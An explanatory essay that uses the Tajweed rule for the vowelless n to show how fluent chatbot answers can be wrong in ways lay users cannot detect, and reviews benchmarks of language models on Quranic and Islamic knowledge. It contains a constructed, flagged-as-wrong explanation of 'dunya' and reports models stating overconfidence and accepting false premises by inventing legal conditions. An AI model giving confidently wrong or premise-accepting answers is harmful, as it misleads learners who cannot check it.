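# Confident AI errors that non-experts cannot detect: the example of a Tajweed recitation rule

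## The problem, and the Tajweed rule that illustrates it

A person learning to recite the Quran reaches the word *dunyā*, "world", and asks a chatbot how to pronounce the n. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of what a user types. It returns a tidy paragraph with the Arabic name of a rule, an explanation and an example. The paragraph may be right, or wrong in one detail that changes how the word sounds. The learner cannot tell which, because judging the answer requires already knowing the rule.

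The same difficulty arises in any narrow field where many people want answers but few know the rules. Quranic recitation is a useful example because manuals set out its exact rules letter by letter, so a specialist can point to the word where an explanation goes wrong.

### Terms

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. A *confident error* is a wrong answer whose wording gives the reader no sign of doubt. If the n in *dunyā* keeps its full sound, then "The n merges into the y" is a confident error. "I think the n merges into the y, but I might be wrong" is just as false, but it contains two *hedges* (words or phrases that signal doubt), so a careful reader would check it. *Abstention* means declining to answer or saying that one does not know, whereas a hedged reply still gives an answer.

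A *lay user* is someone who lacks the training to judge an answer in a given field. For questions about Tajweed, even a heart surgeon or a fluent Arabic speaker is a lay user if they have never studied recitation.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and 80 are right, it is well calibrated at that level; if only 55 are right, it is overconfident. A model that states 50% confidence and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but it is of little help to someone who wants to know how to pronounce a word. Ordinary prose also usually gives no percentage, so readers have to judge the model's confidence from its wording.

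### Tajweed and how people learn it

Tajweed (also spelled tajwid) is the set of rules for pronouncing the Quran correctly when reciting it. The Arabic word means betterment, or doing something well. Al-Husaini, in *Summary of Umdat-ul-Bayan in the Tajweed of the Qur'an*, a course book for Quran centres in Bahrain, defines it as articulating every letter from its precise point in the throat, mouth or nose and giving each letter its "rights" and its "dues". The rights are permanent features of a sound, such as whether the breath flows freely while the reciter makes it. The dues are features that depend on the neighbouring sounds, such as how an n is pronounced before another consonant.

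Students learn all this by listening and reciting. Al-Husaini names four pillars of the discipline: knowing where each letter forms, knowing its characteristics, training the tongue through frequent repetition, and learning orally from expert reciters. In the usual lesson, the student listens to the teacher, then recites while the teacher corrects. The guide *Definition, benefit, and ruling of Tajweed* adds that nobody can learn Tajweed from books alone, since some details can only be learned directly from a teacher, and that recordings of skilled reciters complement a teacher but do not replace one. A student who masters a way of reciting receives a certificate with a chain of teachers, each of whom learned from the one before, and Muslims trace such chains back to the Prophet Muhammad.

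Written texts still play a large part. Many beginners memorise the *Tuḥfah*, a poem by the eighteenth-century Egyptian scholar Sulaymān al-Jamzūrī that teaches the main rules in rhyming couplets. According to *Murshid al Qari Part 2* (2015), a translation with commentary from Al-Tanzīl Institute of Quranic Sciences, many teachers do not qualify students until they have memorised and understood the poem. The commentator, M. Saleem Gaibie, lists the line of teachers connecting him to al-Jamzūrī.

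### Why a mistake matters

Muslims believe the Quran is the verbatim word of God, and al-Husaini writes that the Prophet received it from the angel Gabriel with the rules of Tajweed already applied. On that view, each generation passes on the pronunciation along with the words.

Scholars of recitation divide mistakes into clear and hidden ones. A clear mistake noticeably damages a word, whether or not the meaning changes. In the opening chapter of the Quran, for instance, *anʿamta* means "You have bestowed favour". Changing one vowel gives *anʿamtu*, "I have bestowed favour", which puts the worshipper in the place of God. A hidden mistake makes the recitation less refined but does not change the meaning. Al-Husaini's examples include leaving out a merging or a nasal hum, both of which are part of the rule below. He explains that these mistakes are called hidden because only people who know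 Tajweed can detect them.

Al-Husaini considers a clear mistake forbidden, and sinful if deliberate, but a hidden mistake only disliked. The guide *Hidden and clear errors in recitation* also treats clear mistakes as forbidden by unanimous agreement, but exempts people in a lesson, people with a speech impediment or a foreign accent, and the elderly whose tongues have stiffened. SeekersGuidance's *What Is the Ruling of Tajwid* explicitly puts the rules of the vowelless n in the minor class, so breaking them is disliked.

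Other authorities are stricter or more lenient. Ibn al-Jazarī, a great authority on recitation who died in 1429, held that everyone who recites without applying the rules is sinful. IslamOnline's *Is tajwid a condition for the validity of prayer* reports that his son Aḥmad took this to bind only those who are able to learn, and that recent scholars require only the rules that protect the meaning and regard the others as commendable. IslamQA's *Is it obligatory to read Qur'aan with the rules of Tajweed?* says that it is not obligatory, that a person who pronounces the letters clearly, with the vowels as marked, has done enough, and that Tajweed only makes the recitation more beautiful.

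Under most of these rulings, a learner who follows a wrong account of the vowelless n commits a fault but not a sin, which should temper claims about the harm a chatbot can do here. The error still matters to the learner, who asked in order to recite the text as the Prophet did and may mispronounce the word in prayer for years before a trained teacher hears it.

### The rule of the vowelless n

A vowelless n (*nūn sākinah*) is the Arabic letter n with no vowel after it. The same rule covers *tanwīn*, an extra n at the end of many nouns. The reciter pronounces this n when reading on and drops it when stopping, as the teaching site About Tajweed explains. The script shows it by doubling a vowel mark instead of adding a letter. In both cases, the next letter alone determines which of four treatments the n receives.

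| Next letter | Treatment | Example | Approximate sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ʾ, h, ʿ, ḥ, gh, kh | Clear pronunciation (*iẓhār*) | *anʿamta*, "You have bestowed favour" (1:7) | *anʿamta*, with a plain n |
| y, n, m, w | Merging (*idghām*) with a nasal hum | *fa-man yaʿmal*, "so whoever does" (99:7) | *fa-may yaʿmal*, with a hummed double y |
| l, r | Merging without a nasal hum | *min ladunhu*, "from Him" (4:40) | *mil ladunhu* |
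| b | Conversion to m (*iqlāb*) | *min baʿdi*, "after" (2:27) | *mim baʿdi*, with a hum |
| ṣ, dh, th, k, j, sh, q, s, d, ṭ, z, f, t, ḍ, ẓ | Concealment (*ikhfāʾ*) | *min thamaratin*, "of fruit" (2:25) | the n fades into a hum before th |

The groups contain six, six, one and fifteen letters. Together they include all 28 consonants of the alphabet, so a vowelless n followed by a consonant always falls under one of the four rules.

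Clear pronunciation is the simplest. The reciter says an ordinary n, with no added nasal sound, before any of six letters that form in the throat. The first, written ʾ, is the catch in the voice in the middle of "uh-oh", and it forms at the very back of the throat. Another, ʿ, forms higher up, in the middle of the throat, and has no English counterpart. Abalkheel and Al Toreegi attribute the grouping to distance in *Nasal Assimilation*, a 2025 comparison of Tajweed with English phonology. The tongue makes an n just behind the upper teeth, far from the throat, so the following consonant has little effect on it.

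In merging, the n disappears as a separate sound. Al-Husaini describes two letters becoming a single doubled letter, for which the tongue moves once. Students remember the six letters that cause it by the made-up word *yarmalūn*, which contains them all. Before four of them, the reciter holds a nasal hum (*ghunnah*) for two counts, each roughly as long as a short syllable. Before l and r, there is no hum. The phrase *hudan min rabbihim*, "guidance from their Lord" (Quran 2:5), contains both kinds of merging. The final n of *hudan* merges into the m with a hum, and the n of *min* merges into the r without one, so a trained reciter says *hudam mir rabbihim*.

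Conversion happens only before b. According to the Al-Tanzīl Institute of Quranic Sciences, the reciter must combine three actions: turning the n into an m, humming, and concealing that m instead of pronouncing it firmly.

Concealment applies before all the remaining letters. Al-Husaini places it between clear pronunciation and merging. The hum remains, but the following letter does not double. The tongue prepares for the next consonant while the sound passes through the nose. English speakers do something similar without noticing. In "month", the tongue moves forward to the teeth for the n because th follows, and many people pronounce the n in "input" as an m. Abalkheel and Al Toreegi point out that English speakers do this loosely and mostly in casual speech, whereas a reciter must do it every time and hold the hum for two counts.

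Al-Jamzūrī helps the student remember the fifteen letters of concealment with a line of moral advice whose words begin with those letters.

Abalkheel and Al Toreegi note that printed copies of the Quran put a small sign over an n that stays clear, as in *minhā* (63:8), and omit it where the n changes, as in *min baʿdi*. A lay user who reads Arabic script and knows this convention could use it to catch some wrong answers, but someone working from a transliteration in Latin letters could not.

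### Merging needs two words

An n merges only when it ends one word and the letter it merges into begins the next, a condition that is easy to leave out. If both letters are in the same word, the n is pronounced clearly. Al-Jamzūrī gives this exception its own couplet, directly after covering the four letters that merge with a hum, and illustrates it with *dunyā*.

The condition matters for very few words. Al-Husaini counts four in the whole Quran:

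- *dunyā*, "world" (2:85 and elsewhere)
- *bunyān*, "structure" (61:4 and elsewhere)
- *qinwān*, "clusters of dates" (6:99)
- *ṣinwān*, "growing from one root" (13:4)

He also gives the reason. Arabic has many words with a doubled consonant in the middle, and if reciters merged the n in *qinwān*, it would become *qiwwān* and a listener could mistake it for one of these words. Linguists who work from the sounds instead of the teaching tradition state the same restriction. *N-Behavior in Quranic Reading* (2020) limits merging to an n at the end of a word before a letter at the start of the next, and gives *qinwān* as a form that keeps its n.

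No other part of the rule carries this condition. *The Phonetic Assimilation in Qur'an* notes that concealment and conversion take place both within words and between them. So does clear pronunciation, which occurs within the single word *anʿamta*, for example. A person who has learned these three treatments could reasonably expect merging to work the same way, and would then merge the n in *dunyā* and say *duyyā*. That mistake may be more serious than the usual fault with the vowelless n, because it changes one letter into another, which al-Husaini puts first on his list of clear mistakes.

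Even when the letters are in separate words, the n does not merge in a few fixed places, which About Tajweed's *Exceptions to idghaam* (2002) lists.

### Several readings

A reading (*qirāʾa*) is one of the accepted ways of reciting the Quran, and each has its own detailed rules. Scholars recognise ten readings, which are named after early reciters and have come down through named transmitters. The most widespread today is the reading of ʿĀṣim as his student Ḥafṣ transmitted it, usually called "Hafs". The rule set out above is the Hafs rule.

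Much of the rule holds for the other readings too. Al-Jamzūrī's commentator writes that all the reciters agree on the six letters of merging. But Khalaf's transmission of Ḥamza's reading drops the hum before w and y, according to Al-dirassa's *The Ghunna with the letters Noon and Meen*. A student of Hafs therefore hums in *fa-man yaʿmal* and a student of Khalaf does not, and both are correct. If a chatbot tells the student of Khalaf to hum, its answer is right for most of the world's reciters but wrong for that student. Al-Husaini writes that a pronunciation supported by another accepted reading does not count as a clear mistake, although mixing readings is still not permissible.

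Specialists also disagree about fine details of pronunciation. Abalkheel and Al Toreegi write that the lips do not close completely when an n becomes m before b, but for the parallel case of an original m before b, they report another scholar's description in which the lips stay together. Jam and Esmaeili Dehkordi (2027), in *An Optimality-Theoretic Account of Total Nasal Place/Manner Assimilation*, follow the manuals in saying there is no hum before l and r, yet they cite laboratory measurements in which the n stayed partly nasal there. Someone marking a chatbot's answer would have to allow for such disagreements. But the manuals and the linguists agree on which letters call for which treatment in Hafs, and on the need for two words.

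## A fluent wrong explanation, line by line

There seems to be no published case of a chatbot getting a rule of Tajweed wrong. The nearest documented case is a translation. In *Linguistic Error Analysis in ChatGPT's Translation of Haqq at-Tilāwati*, Khoirina (2025) had ChatGPT translate a chapter of an Arabic recitation manual into Indonesian and counted 37 errors, 28 of them errors of meaning. The chapter begins by quoting "the author of *Ḥaqq al-Tilāwa*", the manual's own title. ChatGPT translated the title word by word and took the Arabic word for "author" in its other sense, "owner", so the Indonesian text attributes the quotation to "the owner of the right to read". The phrase is grammatical, and a reader who has never heard of the book has no reason to suspect that part of it is a title. Some of the 37 errors are matters of taste, though, such as an Indonesian expression for "whoever"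 that Khoirina marks down because another is more usual.

Mistranslating a manual is different from explaining a rule wrongly, so the answer below is a constructed specimen. It shows what such an error can look like and is no evidence of how often current models make it. Suppose a learner asks how to pronounce the n in *dunyā* and receives this:

> In *dunyā*, the n has no vowel. The next letter is y. Y is one of the six letters of merging, which students remember with the word *yarmalūn*. It is also one of the four that take a nasal hum. The n therefore merges into the y, and you say *duyyā*, holding the doubled y through the nose for two counts.

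### Where the answer goes wrong

The first four sentences are true. The mistake starts at "therefore", where the answer fails to apply the condition that the two letters must be in separate words. Here they are in the same word, so the n stays clear.

If the learner had asked about *fa-man yaʿmal* instead, the same reasoning would have given the right pronunciation. The terms, the order of the steps and the tone would be identical, so the learner could not tell the right answer from the wrong one by the wording.

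The first sentence contains a clue to the error. In printed copies, the n of *dunyā* has the small sign that marks a clear n. A reader who knows this convention could reject the answer at once, but one who has learned only that the sign means "no vowel" would take it as the first step towards merging.

The same exception covers *bunyān*, *qinwān* and *ṣinwān*. Like al-Husaini, the Muslim Association of Canada's *Tajweed Curriculum* (2019) explains that merging would lead people to misunderstand the word. Most Arabic words have a root of three consonants, and in these four words the n is the middle one. *Bunyān*, "structure", has the root b-n-y, like the verb *banā*, "he built". If a reciter merged the n, the word would become *buyyān*, and a listener would no longer hear the connection with building.

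### A program that made the same mistake

Even careful people working from a manual can easily leave out the condition. In *An Ontology for the Tajweed of the Quran*, Basharat and Amin describe a program that labels where Tajweed rules apply in the Quran. Working from a printed Tajweed book, they wrote the rules as formal if-then statements. Their rule for conversion, for example, is essentially that if a letter is an n with the no-vowel sign and the next letter is b, then conversion applies.

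That works for conversion, which happens inside words as well as between them. For merging, a program also has to check whether a word has ended. This one didn't check, so it merged the n in all four exception words.

At first the program missed many cases, because the Quranic text leaves the no-vowel sign off an n that changes. Basharat and Amin added the sign where it was missing and wrote that this did not affect the sound of the words. But adding the sign also removed a clue, the visible difference between an n that changes and the n of *dunyā*.

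Five Tajweed experts reviewed the program, but too early to catch the mistake. Before Basharat and Amin added the rules, the experts checked the part that describes individual letters, such as where in the mouth each one forms. They asked 78 questions of their own, in addition to 16 that Basharat and Amin had prepared, and nine of the program's answers were wrong. The last two experts found nothing to correct. Basharat and Amin found the merging error only when they compared the program's output for all 6,236 verses of the Quran with a copy that someone else had already annotated.

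### Looking it up can make things worse

A cautious learner might check the specimen before trusting it, and the obvious thing to look up is whether y is a merging letter. Every list of the six merging letters includes y, and it is the first letter of *yarmalūn*. The learner has then confirmed a true statement and become more confident in a wrong answer.

The missing condition is not hard to find for someone who knows to look for it. The web guide *Idgham of the silent Noon* gives it under the heading "Exceptions", after the letters and their examples. The examples all involve two words, such as *min waliyyin*, "any protector" (2:107), but a beginner has no particular reason to notice the space between them. Iqra Network's *Al-Ith-haar Al-Mutlaq*, a separate post about the exception, refers back to the "very particular condition" in an earlier post on merging. A learner who stops at the list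 of letters will miss the exception. Searching for *dunyā* with "Tajweed" would probably work better than searching for the rule, since *dunyā* is a standard example of the exception.

### What a listener would catch

*Dunyā* is in one respect a poor example, because some people could detect the error without knowing any Tajweed rules. The word appears often in the Quran, and many other languages have borrowed it with the n intact, as in Turkish *dünya* and Malay *dunia*. Anyone who has often heard it would find *duyyā* absurd and distrust the answer.

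*Qinwān*, "clusters of dates", is a better test. It occurs in one verse, and a learner may well read it before hearing it. The same faulty reasoning gives *qiwwān*, which will not sound wrong to someone who has never heard the word.

Listening also helps less with finer details. *Automatic Pronunciation Error Detection and Correction of the Holy Quran's Learners* (Abdelfttah, Khalil and Abbas, 2025) uses recordings of 159 people reciting the same short passage. Someone who had memorised the Quran and knew Tajweed marked them on details such as vowel length and nasal hum, and 106 of the reciters made at least one mistake. Nobody recorded how often they had heard the passage before, so the figure is only a hint that such details are easy to get wrong.

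### Cases that depend on the reading

Adding the two-word condition would correct the answer about *dunyā*, but the rule would still have gaps. Chapter 68 opens with a single letter, n. The reciter says the letter's name, *nūn*, which ends in a vowelless n. The next word is *wa-l-qalam*, "by the pen". The n and the w are in separate words, and w is a merging letter, so a chatbot applying the corrected rule would say that the n merges with a hum. In the most common form of Hafs, the n stays clear. It also stays clear at the opening of chapter 36, where *yā sīn* comes before *wa-l-qurʾān*, "by the Quran".

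About Tajweed's *Exceptions to the rule of (merging)* ties this clear n to Hafs "by way of" the *Shāṭibiyya*, a twelfth-century poem on the readings. It adds that reciters usually stop after the opening letters but may continue. If they stop, they don't pronounce the n directly before the w, so a learner could listen to many recordings of these chapters without hearing this case.

Another exception is *man rāq*, "who can heal?", in 75:27. The n comes before an r in the next word, which would normally give *mar rāq*. Reciters of Hafs instead pause briefly between the two words without taking a breath, which keeps the letters apart. Printed copies mark the pause with a small letter above the word, so here too a reader who knows the signs has some protection.

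Even "in Hafs" is not specific enough, because Hafs allows variants. Abdelfttah and colleagues had to list them to build software that checks recitation. For chapters 36 and 68, they record both the clear n and the merged one, with the clear n as the default. For 75:27, they allow the reciter to continue without the pause. They also include an option to hum when the n merges into l or r, where the usual Hafs rule has no hum.

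Such variants belong to different *routes*, the lines of transmission that branch off after Hafs. The manual in Khoirina's study warns readers not to mix two routes, one recorded in the *Shāṭibiyya* and the other in a later poem by Ibn al-Jazarī. It also explains that one choice can determine another. In Ibn al-Jazarī's route, a reciter may give certain long vowels a short or a medium length, and may pronounce a word in 2:245 with either s or ṣ, but anyone who chooses the short length must also choose ṣ. A chatbot could take each detail from a respectable source and still describe a recitation that nobody has handed down. The manual cites one scholar, al-Nuwayrī, who considered such mixing forbidden, disliked or blameworthy.

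The manual also quotes al-Qasṭallānī, who held that recitation rests on what a student receives from a teacher and passes on, and that independent reasoning and analogy have no place in it. The wrong explanation is an argument by analogy: the n merges before y in *fa-man yaʿmal*, so it must merge before y in *dunyā*. In this tradition, analogy is the wrong method even when it gives the right sound.

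### Who could notice each fault

Besides omitting a condition, a fluent explanation may give a made-up reason, cite a text that does not support it, or combine details from different readings. The table uses constructed examples.

| Fault | Example | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| False attribution | "In his poem, al-Jamzūrī merges the n of *dunyā*." | Anyone who opens a translation of the poem |
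| Missing condition | "The n of *qinwān* merges into the w." | A student who has learned the exceptions |
| Invented reason | "The n of *dunyā* stays clear because the word is foreign." | Someone who knows Arabic word roots or has studied the theory of Tajweed |
| Readings mixed together | "With the short vowels, you may use s or ṣ in 2:245." | A teacher trained in that route |

A false attribution takes the least expertise to catch, because the reader can look up the cited source. The blog post *Large Language Models (LLMs) are hallucinating in Arabic about the Quran* (2025) documents a real case. In an answer about truth and lying, ChatGPT-4o quoted a genuine verse but gave its location as 58:14–15 instead of 63:4. Verses 58:14–15 are also about people who swear to lies, so the reference looks plausible until someone checks it.

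Specialists make slips of this sort too. In an English note, Abdelfttah and colleagues place a phrase from chapter 69 in chapter 46, although the Arabic heading directly above gives the right chapter. Another of their notes, on *irkab maʿanā* ("come aboard with us"), describes the merging of an n, but the letter that merges there is b. A reader who knows the Arabic alphabet can see the problem at once, while someone relying on the English note has nothing to compare it with.

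Catching a missing condition usually takes some training. *Hidden and clear errors in recitation* divides hidden mistakes into minor and severe, and classes merging a sound that should stay clear as minor. By that account, reciters in general, but not the public, would recognise the mistake. *Dunyā* is an exception only because so many people know the word.

A learner can go on believing an invented reason even while taking regular lessons. One who thinks the n of *dunyā* stays clear because the word is foreign will still pronounce it correctly, so the teacher will hear nothing to correct. The false belief will become apparent only if the learner repeats it or applies it to another word. A reciter who learned mainly by ear may not know the traditional reason either.

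Mixed readings are the hardest to catch, because each detail is correct in some reading. A certified teacher of the learner's transmission and route is best placed to notice them. Al-Kharusi, Hayat and colleagues (2025) write in *A Critical Review of the Need for Knowledge-Centric Evaluation of Quranic Recitation* that qualified instructors are scarce, especially outside Muslim-majority regions. Learners in those places probably also have the most reason to ask a chatbot.

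## How chatbots score on Quranic and Islamic knowledge

Researchers have tested chatbots on related abilities, such as identifying a verse, answering questions about Islamic scholarship and listing the conditions of a legal rule. None of the tests cited here has a chatbot explain a rule of Tajweed, so the results are only indirect evidence about an answer like the one on *dunyā*. No model tested was released after early 2026, and many are much older, so the results don't show how well current models perform.

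### Knowing the verses

*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models between December 2025 and March 2026 on 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic. The questions cover the Quran (2,013), hadith, which are reports of what the Prophet said and did (4,000), and Islamic law (4,000). Each question has four options, so random guessing would give 25%. Average accuracy across the three subjects ranged from 39.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, to 93.8% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On the Quran questions, the same two models scored 32.4% and 99.3%.

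More than half of the Quran questions give a chapter and verse number and ask the model to pick the verse's text from four options. Most of the others quote a verse and ask which chapter it comes from, and 114 ask how many verses a chapter has. In the first type, the wrong options are hard to dismiss because they include the most similar verse from elsewhere in the Quran and a verse two places away. Another option is that no such verse exists, which is correct when the chapter has fewer verses than the number given.

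None of the questions concerns recitation. Abdelaal and colleagues removed the vowel marks from the Arabic text, along with the small sign over an n that stays clear, so the text cannot show that the n in *dunyā* is pronounced clearly. A model could identify every verse containing *dunyā* and still give the wrong pronunciation.

A high score in one area does not guarantee a high score in another. DeepSeek v3.2 gave the right number of verses for 113 of the 114 chapters, but matched a verse number to its text only 41.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 94.6% on the Quran and 72.7% on law. Fanar-Sadiq, a system that looks up Islamic texts before answering, scored 94.4% on the Quran and 72.9% on hadith. Results vary so much between these closely related subjects that a good score on verses is weak evidence of accuracy on recitation rules.

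Accuracy can be higher still when the model is given the text. In *Evaluating an AI Model's Qur'anic Recall and Citation*, Maragha (2026) gave ChatGPT-5 the whole Quran in Arabic and English and tested it on 120 randomly chosen verses. It completed every verse correctly in both languages when given the first few words. When given a verse, it named the chapter and verse number correctly every time in English and 97% of the time in Arabic. Maragha attributes the Arabic misses to loading errors.

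This tests look-up rather than memory. Such a look-up should prevent errors like ChatGPT-4o's misplaced reference to 63:4. It would not help with *dunyā*, because the Quran does not state its own recitation rules, and Maragha also removed the vowel marks.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

Learners ask chatbots questions without giving them answer options to choose from. Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without options to see how much the options help, in *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*. Their test, IslamicTurathBench, has 3,465 questions in Arabic from 35 works in seven fields, including law, theology and the study of the Quran. It includes 2,276 multiple-choice questions, 417 open questions that come with a passage containing the answer, and 772 open questions without one. The questions span three levels, from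 beginners' questions that mostly call for facts and definitions from introductory books to advanced ones that may involve weighing conflicting views.

Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions from passages chosen by a researcher in Islamic studies, who discarded unsuitable drafts and edited the rest. Three professors then reviewed the questions. After trial runs produced suspicious results for 462 questions, the experts rechecked these and corrected 112, including 12 multiple-choice questions whose answer key had the wrong option.

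Ten systems took the test between December 2025 and March 2026. On a scale from 0 to 1, their overall scores ranged from 0.543 for ALLaM-2-7B, a small Arabic model, to 0.889 for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1 came second with 0.826. The table gives the average score of all ten systems.

| Format | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.847 | 0.803 | 0.772 | 0.808 |
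| Open question with a passage | 0.932 | 0.862 | 0.734 | 0.843 |
| Open question without a passage | 0.679 | 0.534 | 0.509 | 0.574 |

Every system did worst on open questions without a passage, the closest of the three formats to what a learner asks. On average, the systems did better on advanced multiple-choice questions than on beginners' questions that they had to answer without help. GPT-5.1 answered 95.3% of the Quran questions correctly in the test by Abdelaal and colleagues, but here it scored 0.684 on open questions without a passage. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3% in that earlier test and 0.796 on the open questions here.

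Guessing accounts for part of the gap. If a system guesses at random on some four-option questions and answers the rest correctly, a score of 0.808 means that it answered about 74% without guessing, since (0.808 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.74. That is still well above 0.574. The comparison is rough because the two formats use different questions and only open answers can earn partial credit.

Two language models graded the open answers, and a third decided when their scores differed by more than 0.2. The graders were told to deduct marks in proportion to what was missing and how serious any error was. An explanation of merging that listed all six letters but left out the two-word condition might therefore get most of the marks. One of the two regular graders and the model that drafted the questions were both Gemini models, which may have favoured Gemini 3 Pro somewhat.

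Gaben and colleagues also had the systems state their confidence in each open answer as a percentage. The systems were consistently overconfident. On questions without a passage, GPT-5.1's average confidence was about 25 percentage points above its average score.

Stated confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were weak. Gaben and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if more confident answers are always better and 0 if confidence and quality are unrelated. On questions without a passage, it was 0.502 for GPT-5.1 and only 0.137 for Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate system.

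#### The professors' scores

Three professors of Islamic studies answered 148 of the questions. They had three days and could not consult books or search engines. The same models graded the professors' open answers. The table compares their average score with those of four systems on the same questions.

| | Multiple choice | Open, with a passage | Open, without a passage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
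| Professors | 0.884 | 0.632 | 0.748 | 0.754 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.771 | 0.900 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.870 | 0.917 | 0.667 | 0.818 |
| ALLaM-2-34B | 0.830 | 0.827 | 0.704 | 0.787 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.783 | 0.909 | 0.611 | 0.767 |

All four systems scored higher than the professors overall, mainly because of the questions that came with a passage. The professors did worse on these than on the questions without one, which is odd because the passage contained the answer. They may have written shorter answers and lost marks for completeness. On the questions without a passage, only Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than the professors, and its lead of 0.023 on 42 questions is too small to mean much.

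The professors also had to answer questions from all seven fields, including those outside their specialities, so Gaben and colleagues describe the panel as a baseline for generalists, not the best a specialist could do. The relevant specialist for Tajweed would be a certified teacher, and the panel's results don't show how a chatbot would compare with one.

None of the 35 works is a Tajweed manual. Five are general works on the Quran. Such books can touch on recitation, so a few questions may concern it, but those questions have no separate score.

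### Exact conditions

The answer about *dunyā* was wrong because it left out a condition. The nearest parallel in these tests comes from Islamic law, where a contract may be valid only if it meets every condition on a fixed list. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 718 questions from 38 legal texts, which represent seven schools of law, each with its own rulings and methods.

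OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, with 67.65% of its answers correct and 21.25% hallucinated. These figures give 13 tasks equal weight, although one has only five questions. If every question counts equally instead, GPT-5 got about 77% right and hallucinated on about 17%. Its accuracy is higher by this measure partly because 267 of the questions ask only whether a particular book discusses a particular concept, and most of the models did well on those.

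In 34 of the questions, the models had to list or apply exact conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 56%. GPT-5 scored 44%, or 47% when the prompt included worked examples. It did much better at explaining the reason behind a ruling, scoring 83% without examples and 78% with them. Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that models can generalise from broad legal principles but lack precise knowledge of the texts. The samples are small, so the exact percentages could easily have been different, but most of the other models showed the same gap.

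If Tajweed is similar, a chatbot may explain well why an n changes before certain consonants but omit the condition that the n and the consonant must be in separate words. A learner would find the omission hard to notice because a sensible explanation makes the whole answer more convincing.

#### Mistakes in the question

Some of the questions contained a deliberate mistake. One was about *salam*, a sale in which the buyer pays now for goods that the seller delivers later. It asked for the eight things that Abū Ḥanīfa, the founder of the Hanafi school, required the contract to mention, but he required only six. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick listed eight, including that the seller must be able to deliver the goods, and added that "the exact 8 conditions" needed checking in Hanafi sources. This caveat repeated the false number, so a reader who followed the advice would look for two conditions that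 do not exist.

Six of the nine models accepted such false assumptions more than 40% of the time, and the worst did so 86% of the time. A learner can easily make the same kind of mistake by asking why the n merges in *dunyā* instead of whether it does. A chatbot that accepts the assumption will invent a reason for the wrong pronunciation.

Elmahjub and colleagues scored omissions more leniently than false statements. They counted every incorrect answer as a hallucination, but a partly correct answer only if it contained something invented. By that standard, a list of the six merging letters without the two-word condition would be partly correct and not a hallucination, while the statement "The n of *dunyā* merges" would be incorrect and therefore a hallucination. A learner who applied the incomplete list to *dunyā* would also wrongly merge the n.

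#### The right answer for someone else

An answer can be correct in one school of law and wrong in another, as with the readings of the Quran. Abdelaal and colleagues found that models sometimes gave the ruling of a different school from the one in the question.

They also wrote 800 questions that name no school and offer four correct options, one from each of the main Sunni schools. A model with no preference would choose each school about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash chose almost evenly among the four. After correcting for the uneven results that 26 separate tests would produce by chance, Abdelaal and colleagues found a statistically significant preference only in Claude Opus 4.5. Chatbots may also have a default reading of the Quran, most likely Hafs, but none of these tests would reveal it.

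### Translating a Tajweed manual

Khoirina's translation study concerned recitation, but it did not test ChatGPT's knowledge of any rule, because the manual supplied the content. The translated chapter is about mixing readings and routes, not the vowelless n.

In many of the 28 errors of meaning that Khoirina counted, ChatGPT translated a technical term literally, although Indonesian students of recitation use the Arabic word. For example, it translated *talfīq*, the manual's term for mixing readings, as "uniting" in one passage, with the Arabic word in brackets, and as "mixing" in the next, without the Arabic. A reader new to the subject might not realise that both passages describe the same thing. ChatGPT also translated *talaqqī*, which means learning a recitation directly from a teacher, as "receiving".

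These translations are imprecise, but a reader could still follow most of the argument. Khoirina found nothing to correct in the passage warning against mixing the two routes of Hafs, and praised its wording.

In one place, ChatGPT's translation is better than the correction. The manual criticises people who learn to recite from books or by copying reciters on the radio, and calls the result a kind of lying about how the Quran was handed down. ChatGPT conveyed this correctly. Khoirina read the Arabic word *bāb* as "chapter", although here it is part of a phrase meaning "a kind of", so the suggested translation says that the topic belongs in a chapter on lying. This mistake is of the same type as ChatGPT's "owner", and is another reason not to treat the total of 37 errors as a measure of how well ChatGPT handles the subject.

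### Hearing a rule applied

Explaining a rule and hearing whether someone has followed it are separate abilities. A text-only chatbot could describe concealment perfectly but be unable to check a learner's recitation, while a speech model could detect that an n sounds wrong but be unable to identify which rule applies.

For their recitation software, Abdelfttah and colleagues programmed the Tajweed rules as a sequence of 26 steps that turn the written Quran into a detailed script of how it should sound. They then trained a speech model on recordings by expert reciters to transcribe recitation into the same script. The model only had to recognise the sounds because the rules were already programmed. A difference between the two scripts points to a possible mistake.

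It got only about 0.5% of the letters and vowels wrong in experts' recordings that were not used in training, compared with 5.8% for learners. Abdelfttah and colleagues measured its performance on individual rules with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. A perfect score is 1. The 159 learners' recordings all come from verse 5:109, which ends with *innaka anta ʿallāmu l-ghuyūb*, "You are the Knower of the unseen".

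| Sound | F1 score |
|---|---|
| The slight bounce on the final b of *ghuyūb* | 0.953 |
| The doubled n of *innaka* | 0.869 |
| The concealed n of *anta* | 0.453 |

Abdelfttah and colleagues explain that a concealed n and a clear one sound very similar and that people also find them hard to tell apart, which makes the low score for the concealed n less surprising. In one recording they examine, the reciter pronounced a full n and held it too long, and the model did not detect the error. Only one person labelled the recordings, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may be cases on which two teachers would disagree.

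The verse contains no n that merges into another letter, so these results do not show whether the software would detect a learner saying *duyyā*. That mistake replaces the n with a y and should be easier to hear than a poorly concealed n.

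## Why models get rare rules wrong

Nobody seems to have traced a chatbot's error in Tajweed to its cause. The evidence comes from mathematics and from experiments on other subjects, such as bibliographies and Japanese verbs, so applying any of it to *dunyā* is an inference.

### Errors from error-free text

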